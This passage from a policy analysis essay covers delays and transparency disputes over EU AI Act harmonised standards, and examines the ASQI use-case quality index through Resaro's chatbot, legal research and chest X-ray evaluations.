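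Suppose the provider wants to show that its program finds at least 90% of suitable nurses. It tests the program on 1,000 random applications, 50 of them from suitable people, and the program finds 45. That is exactly 90%, but with only 50 suitable applicants, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. A stricter test would give a program with a true rate of 90% or less at most a 5% chance of passing. With 50 suitable applicants, such a test allows at most one miss. A program with a true rate of exactly 90% would miss none with a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and exactly one with a probability of 50 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁹, or about 2.9%. Its chance of passing would therefore be about 3.4%, but allowing a second miss would raise that to about 11%.

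One auditor could therefore read a result of 45 out of 50 as a pass, and another could read it as a clear failure. A standard can prevent this disagreement by requiring a confidence level and a sampling method, without setting a performance threshold. So a technical committee is better suited to this task than to deciding how many nurses a program may miss.

The drafts answer the criticism only in part. The risk management draft requires a test plan and has a clause on testing in real-world conditions. However, it defines the domain through the Act's concept of intended purpose, which includes the "specific context and conditions of use" as the provider describes them. "Sorting applications for nursing jobs" would fit that definition, but it doesn't determine whether the sample should include applicants with foreign diplomas, on whom the program may do much worse. The provider sets the minimum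 performance level itself. prEN 18229-4 should specify details such as whether the provider has to use independent random samples, so the criticism still stood on accuracy in general in December 2026.

### Missed deadlines

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The European Parliament's research service reports that CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

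Hallensleben's own forecasts were also too early. In May 2025 he expected most drafts to go to enquiry from the third quarter of the year, with the high-risk rules applying from August 2026. The quality management draft did not go out until 30 October, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*. By January 2026 he had moved the main enquiry period to between November 2025 and May 2026 and put a question mark after the August deadline. This forecast was more accurate, as the computer vision, risk management and logging drafts all went out by the end of May, but human oversight came later and accuracy had barely started. He had also expected the Commission to request standards on general-purpose AI models in the second half of 2025, but it had still not done so in October 2026.

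In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work by setting a target of the last quarter of 2026, giving six delayed drafts to a small drafting group and allowing a standard to skip the formal vote if its enquiry went well (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). If a standard skips the vote, the committee deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version. CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary. The measures protect the first of Hallensleben's deliverables at the expense of the second, because a trade union whose objection is left for the next version hasn't really joined a consensus on the current one.

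Haste may also have affected how well the documents fit together. The risk management draft of May 2026 refers to a standard on "logging, transparency and human oversight", although the committee was splitting these subjects into three parts.

The 2026 amendments postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The accuracy standard may still not be ready in time. EN 18286 took almost a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation. At that pace, the accuracy draft would have to go to enquiry by mid-December 2026 to be cited before the first date, which would leave providers no time to apply it. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it wasn't planning to write substitute specifications at that stage but could issue guidance, which wouldn't carry the presumption of conformity.

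### Who takes part, and who can see it

The consensus behind the standards came under official scrutiny after Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. The group argued that a few large companies dominate the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, and make the minutes and working documents public.

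The Commission replied that it doesn't have the affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and a code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who the others are or whom they work for. The Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence against the complaint, because the results are on a platform the public can't access and "independents" could include the consultants whose clients the group wanted to know about.

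The Commission's list of participants is more persuasive. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group on quality and risk management. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. No consumer group or trade union took part in VDE SPEC 90012. But these organisations have little money for the work. The EU gives the trade union confederation an average of about €366,000 a year for all its standardisation activities, of which AI is one.

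The Commission also refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21, because the ban on conflicts of interest in those rules would exclude companies that make AI systems and much of the expertise. That is a good reason not to copy the ban, but publishing affiliations would exclude nobody. The Commission also argued that the public has no overriding right to see drafts and minutes, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited. By the time a standard is cited, however, the committee has already decided matters such as who sets the acceptable level of risk.

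In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for a meeting to explore whether the Commission could legally require more openness from the standards bodies. She closed the case on 25 November and found no maladministration, as summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions, which her office publicised two days later in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Progress depends largely on whether CEN and CENELEC cooperate, because they are private organisations that write their own confidentiality rules.

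## 2025 to 2026: measuring the quality of AI systems by use case

Even a complete set of harmonised standards wouldn't help an employer choose between two CV sorters that both comply with them. In his January 2026 talk, Hallensleben called compliance "the expected baseline" and said it was not a feature of quality. Buyers also want to know which of two systems is better and whether a system is good enough to use.

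Hallensleben (2025), in *AI Solutions Quality Index (ASQI)*, compares buying AI to buying a car from a dealer who answers every question about speed, safety and running costs with some version of "trust me". Car buyers wouldn't accept this. They expect independently measured figures for things like stopping distance and fuel consumption. Buyers of a claims-handling chatbot or landing software for drones get mostly marketing prose, and any metrics usually describe the underlying model instead of the whole product. In-house developers, similarly, don't know when they can stop testing.

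Hallensleben's comparison assumes that no dealer will offer an illegal car, which is reasonable because authorities approve car models before they go on sale. AI doesn't have that baseline yet. The AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet, and they will rely mostly on self-assessment. Most customer service chatbots aren't high-risk, and the Act's main requirement for them is that people are told they are talking to a machine. For these products, a measure of quality would also have to cover much of what the approval process covers for cars.

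### The design rules

Hallensleben's answer is the AI Solutions Quality Index (ASQI), which has a set of graded indicators for each class of use. In May 2025 he described it as a project started within Resaro, which was building industry "coalitions of the willing" to develop it. His essay that year set out seven design rules, and *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, a 2026 report by Partnership on AI and Resaro, has eight. Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, but Resaro led the work on this report.

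Each index covers one class of use because quality means different things in different products. How well a program handles medical terms matters to a hospital but not to an accountant. The class also has to be broad enough to include competing products so that buyers can compare them. Within an index, the wording has to make sense to managers, lawyers and engineers. If a company asks for "explainability", the governance team may want reasons to give the people affected, but the engineers may produce a saliency map, an image that marks the parts of the input that most influenced the output.

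ASQI grades each indicator from A to E. A pass mark can't separate two systems that both pass, and grades let a buyer accept a weaker result on one indicator in return for a better one elsewhere. An index for CV sorters might ask what share of suitable applicants the program finds, with an A for at least 95%, a B for 90%, a C for 80%, a D for 60% and an E for anything less. (These levels are invented.)

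The meaning of the lowest level, E, has changed. In Hallensleben's essay, people would choose it for an indicator they don't really worry about. In the 2026 report, it means "inadequate performance". A team of five that doesn't care how a program copes with heavy traffic could accept an E under the earlier wording, but under the later wording, whoever wrote the index has already judged an E to be unacceptable.

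The rule on testing is the clearest break with VDE SPEC 90012, whose grades depend mostly on documents. ASQI links its indicators to technical tests that software can run, and translates the results back into the plain wording of the levels. Automation makes the tests easy to repeat and lets other people check the results. Resaro's testing framework, ASQI Engineer, is open source, and organisations can use it to run indices they have written. The rule has also become stricter. In January 2026 Hallensleben wanted indicators to be measurable "to a large extent" through technical tests, while the later report requires such tests for every indicator.

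The number of indicators has fallen. Hallensleben recommended about two dozen in both his essay and his January talk, arguing that a single number lumps too much together and a hundred would confuse people. The 2026 report gives much the same reason for using around fifteen, and Resaro used twelve for a government chatbot. Since much the same argument is used for both two dozen and fifteen, the number is probably a rule of thumb.

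An index should also fit existing frameworks, such as the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, so that a company can reuse its test results as evidence of compliance. Partnership on AI and Resaro add that ASQI doesn't replace compliance. An index should also describe a system's two or three core tasks using terms from widely recognised catalogues, so that testers can reuse indicators for other products. Hallensleben left this rule out of his January talk, but the report includes it again.

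### No overall score

The 2026 report added the rule that indicators should be independent of each other, so that a good result for accuracy can't hide a bad one for robustness. Strict independence seems unlikely, because a chatbot that often invents facts will do badly both on accuracy and on a robustness test that checks whether its answers stay correct when users misspell their questions. But an index can at least report the two results separately.

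For the same reason, Partnership on AI and Resaro reject a single composite score, which they compare to "adding up apples and oranges". Averaging, as in VDE SPEC 90012, would give a chatbot with an A for accuracy and an E for resistance to manipulation the same score as one with a C for both, although a ministry could hardly put the first on a public website.

Without an overall score, a buyer who compares two products on twelve letters each still has to decide which indicators matter most. This leaves the weighting to the buyer, who knows more about the intended use than whoever wrote the index.

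### A chatbot, a legal research tool and chest X-rays

Resaro describes three cases in the report. In the first, the interior ministry of Baden-Württemberg, a German state, wanted a chatbot to answer citizens' questions about its annual crime statistics, so that they wouldn't have to search a PDF of several hundred pages. The chatbot used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant passages and a language model then writes an answer from them. The launch was due only weeks before a state election, so a wrong or biased answer about crime could have been very embarrassing.

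The twelve indicators covered factual accuracy, robustness, safety, security and efficiency. For robustness, Resaro tested repeated questions, odd spellings and questions outside the chatbot's subject. For safety, it looked for bias, stereotypes and toxic behaviour. For security, it tried prompt injections (inputs written to make a model ignore its instructions) in single messages and over longer conversations. The minister received a recommendation built around the twelve grades, while ministry staff could examine individual prompts to see where the chatbot failed and whether those failures mattered.

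The minister approved the launch, and Resaro reports that the chatbot has since performed in line with expectations. Resaro published examples of the indicators and their levels, but not the chatbot's grades or the grades the minister would have considered too low. Much like the car dealer's customers, citizens who use the chatbot therefore know that someone judged it good enough.

In the second case, Resaro tested a question-and-answer tool on a legal research platform for accuracy, leaks of confidential information and consistency. The tool also used retrieval-augmented generation. Resaro measured leaks by how often attempts to extract things like the tool's hidden instructions succeeded. To test consistency, it repeated questions word for word, then varied them with typos, synonyms and changes of tone, and checked whether the legal conclusions stayed the same.

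It split accuracy into two metrics. Correctness is the share of the claims in a reference answer that also appear in the tool's answer. Faithfulness is the share of the tool's claims that the retrieved sources support. Suppose the reference answer makes four claims based on the leading judgment, but the tool retrieves a less relevant judgment and makes five claims. That judgment supports all five, but only one of them is in the reference answer. The tool's faithfulness is 100% and its correctness is 25%.

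The real tool had a similar problem. It was highly faithful to the sources it retrieved, but it often failed to find the most relevant ones in its own database. A lawyer who checked its citations would have found them accurate and might not have noticed what was missing. The language model wasn't the main problem, so the operator's engineers could then concentrate on improving the search. This is the best of the three cases because the test found a specific fault that an overall accuracy score would have obscured. However, Resaro gives no figures for faithfulness or retrieval and doesn't report how the tool did on correctness, leaks or consistency.

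In the third case, a large healthcare provider wanted software to pick out abnormal chest X-rays at its polyclinics, so that radiologists could look at those first. Resaro compared the software's accuracy with that of a practising radiologist. It measured sensitivity (the share of abnormal images the software flags) and specificity (the share of normal images it does not flag), and checked whether performance held up across different image qualities, recording conditions and kinds of patients. It also assessed how safely the software handed cases over to the radiologist.

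Much of the work went into choosing the point at which the software should flag an image. For example, given 1,000 X-rays of which 100 are abnormal, the software might catch 98 of the abnormal ones at a cautious setting and wrongly flag 270 normal ones, which makes it right 72.8% of the time. At a stricter setting, it might catch only 85 but wrongly flag just 45, which makes it right 94% of the time. The stricter setting is more accurate overall but misses 15 patients instead of two. The evaluation led to a pilot at one polyclinic. Resaro did not publish the software's sensitivity, its specificity or the setting that the provider chose.

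According to the report's conclusion, Resaro has also applied ASQI in defence and financial services, but the report contains no case from either field. More importantly, none of the three cases compares competing products. The cases offer some support for the claim that ASQI can help an organisation decide whether a system is good enough, but they don't test the other half of Hallensleben's argument, that it can show which of two systems is better.

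### What testing needs around it

Unlike most buyers, the ministry could give a tester access to the system, could pay for the work, and had a minister who wanted to see the results before deciding. The four reports in Partnership on AI and Resaro's series on AI assurance deal largely with how to make these conditions more common.

Outside testers can't evaluate an AI system if its vendor won't give them access. The report on demand lists restricted access as a barrier to outside assurance, along with fragmented regulation and low awareness of the risks. It recommends that governments require assurance when they buy or fund AI, and that insurers develop cover for AI risks. The procurement recommendation seems the most promising, because a vendor that wants a large public contract has a good reason to allow testing.

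The test must resemble real use. A medical transcription program may do well on clean studio recordings and badly with accents, background noise and people who interrupt each other. Testing for such conditions usually takes field studies, experts and new data, which smaller organisations often can't afford. ASQI is supposed to lower the cost by making tests reusable. Resaro's *KI-Nachweise für Kritische Infrastrukturen* (2026), a sales sheet for operators of critical infrastructure, offers a six- to eight-week trial covering one use of AI for just under €50,000 before tax. A power company can afford that, but a small firm that wants to check a €5,000 chatbot will probably have to do without it.

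The trial begins with a workshop in which Resaro and the customer agree on the indicators. This helps make the test relevant, but it weakens the comparison with cars. If two hospitals settle on different indicators, neither they nor a third hospital deciding which product to buy can compare the results. A common vocabulary helps only if customers also use the same questions and levels.

The series also recommends shared competency frameworks and professional standards for assessors, so that buyers can tell whether an assessor is skilled and impartial. Assessment also has to continue after deployment, because both the system and the way people use it can change.

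### How far the grades can be trusted

If buyers came to rely on ASQI, vendors would tune their products to its tests. Partnership on AI and Resaro make this criticism of existing benchmarks, citing Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Automated tests are particularly easy to tune to, because a vendor that has them can run them every night. They recommend using realistic tasks and representative data, and continuing to revise the methods. Testing on a customer's own data would also help, since the vendor may never have seen it, but it makes results from different customers harder to compare. A shared pool of secret test cases that the tester regularly replaces would probably work better, but it would need funding.

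Letter grades can also look more certain than they are. On the invented scale above, the earlier CV sorter that found 45 of 50 suitable applicants gets a B, but the sample is so small that its true level could be anything from a D to an A. Automation makes it easier to run more tests, but somebody still has to find more applicants and judge which of them are suitable. According to the report, an advantage of the five levels is that they spare decision makers "unnecessary detail or precision", but leaving out that detail is sensible only if the test is large enough to distinguish the levels.

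Partnership on AI and Resaro acknowledge that even a large test only measures a system at one point in time. They say that assurance has to continue after launch and that governance must deal with the remaining risk. Automated tests make continued assurance easier, because the ministry could rerun all of them whenever its supplier changed the language model. But rerunning them wouldn't reveal that citizens had begun to ask questions the tests didn't cover.

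Under ASQI, the organisation that deploys a system decides what is good enough. This remains a value judgement, and the suggested considerations include the intended users, human performance and tolerable risk. Leaving the decision to the organisation works well when a company buys a tool to take its own meeting notes, since the company itself will suffer from the mistakes. An employer that accepts a D for finding suitable applicants bears only part of the harm, because the applicants it overlooks lose the chance of a job and had no say in the threshold. A comparison with human recruiters would give the employer a less arbitrary starting point, but wouldn't settle how much better the program should be.

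Human oversight is hard to fit into the scheme. Software can send a chatbot 10,000 prompts overnight, but it can't find out whether a tired clerk would overrule a bad recommendation. The report rightly says that testing and governance depend on each other and that test results should inform the design of oversight, but it doesn't explain how to grade the oversight itself. Since every indicator must have an automatable test, an index's writers have to leave such qualities out or replace them with something easier to measure. The X-ray evaluation was better for including the handover to the radiologist, even though it is hard to see how software alone could test that. Hallensleben's "to a large extent" was a better rule than requiring an automatable test for every indicator.

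### Resaro's interests and the route through ETSI

Resaro has a commercial interest in arguing that AI needs independent testing. It designed ASQI, sells the tests, runs them on its own platform and wrote the case studies that present them as a success. Its sales sheet tells operators of critical infrastructure that the AI Act and other laws require exactly the kind of evidence it offers. This exaggerates what the AI Act requires of operators. The duties to document a high-risk system and prove its accuracy fall mainly on the provider, so an operator that buys a finished system doesn't normally need to prepare its own conformity file.

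Resaro responds to doubts about its independence by saying that it works only in the interest of operators, not for AI vendors. That removes one conflict of interest, but the distinction between operators and vendors isn't always clear. The operator of the legal research platform, for example, also supplied the tool to lawyers. An operator that has already spent money on a system may also want a good result as much as a vendor does. The open-source software is a stronger safeguard because other people can inspect it and run their own tests, though publishing the results of the three cases would have been stronger still.

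Hallensleben's own position is more delicate because he chairs the committee that writes standards for the AI Act while working for a company that sells evidence of compliance with it. His employer could benefit whether the standards required detailed tests, which would create more work for testing companies, or stayed vague, which would leave more room for ASQI. This makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether the interest has had any effect. He is open about both posts and listed them together on the title slide of his Nicosia talk on standards, in which the slides on quality were labelled as a Resaro company deck. The power of the national standards bodies limits how much the chair of JTC 21 could help an employer, but the committee's secrecy makes it difficult for the public to check.

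Resaro is also trying to turn ASQI into a standard through ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, which is separate from CEN and CENELEC. According to Resaro's July 2026 sales sheet, the work is under way as TS 104 306, and Resaro leads the drafting as rapporteur. ETSI doesn't appear to have published the text yet. Like VDE SPEC 90012, the standard wouldn't confer the presumption of conformity, but it could give buyers a common method that no longer belongs to one company, provided that Resaro's competitors and customers have a real say in it.

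The AI Trust Alliance has made less visible progress. Hallensleben presented it in 2022 as the body that would license the A to G label. By January 2026 he had widened its subject from trustworthiness to quality, but his slides still showed only "current stakeholders in the discussions", and no announcement of its founding seems to have followed.
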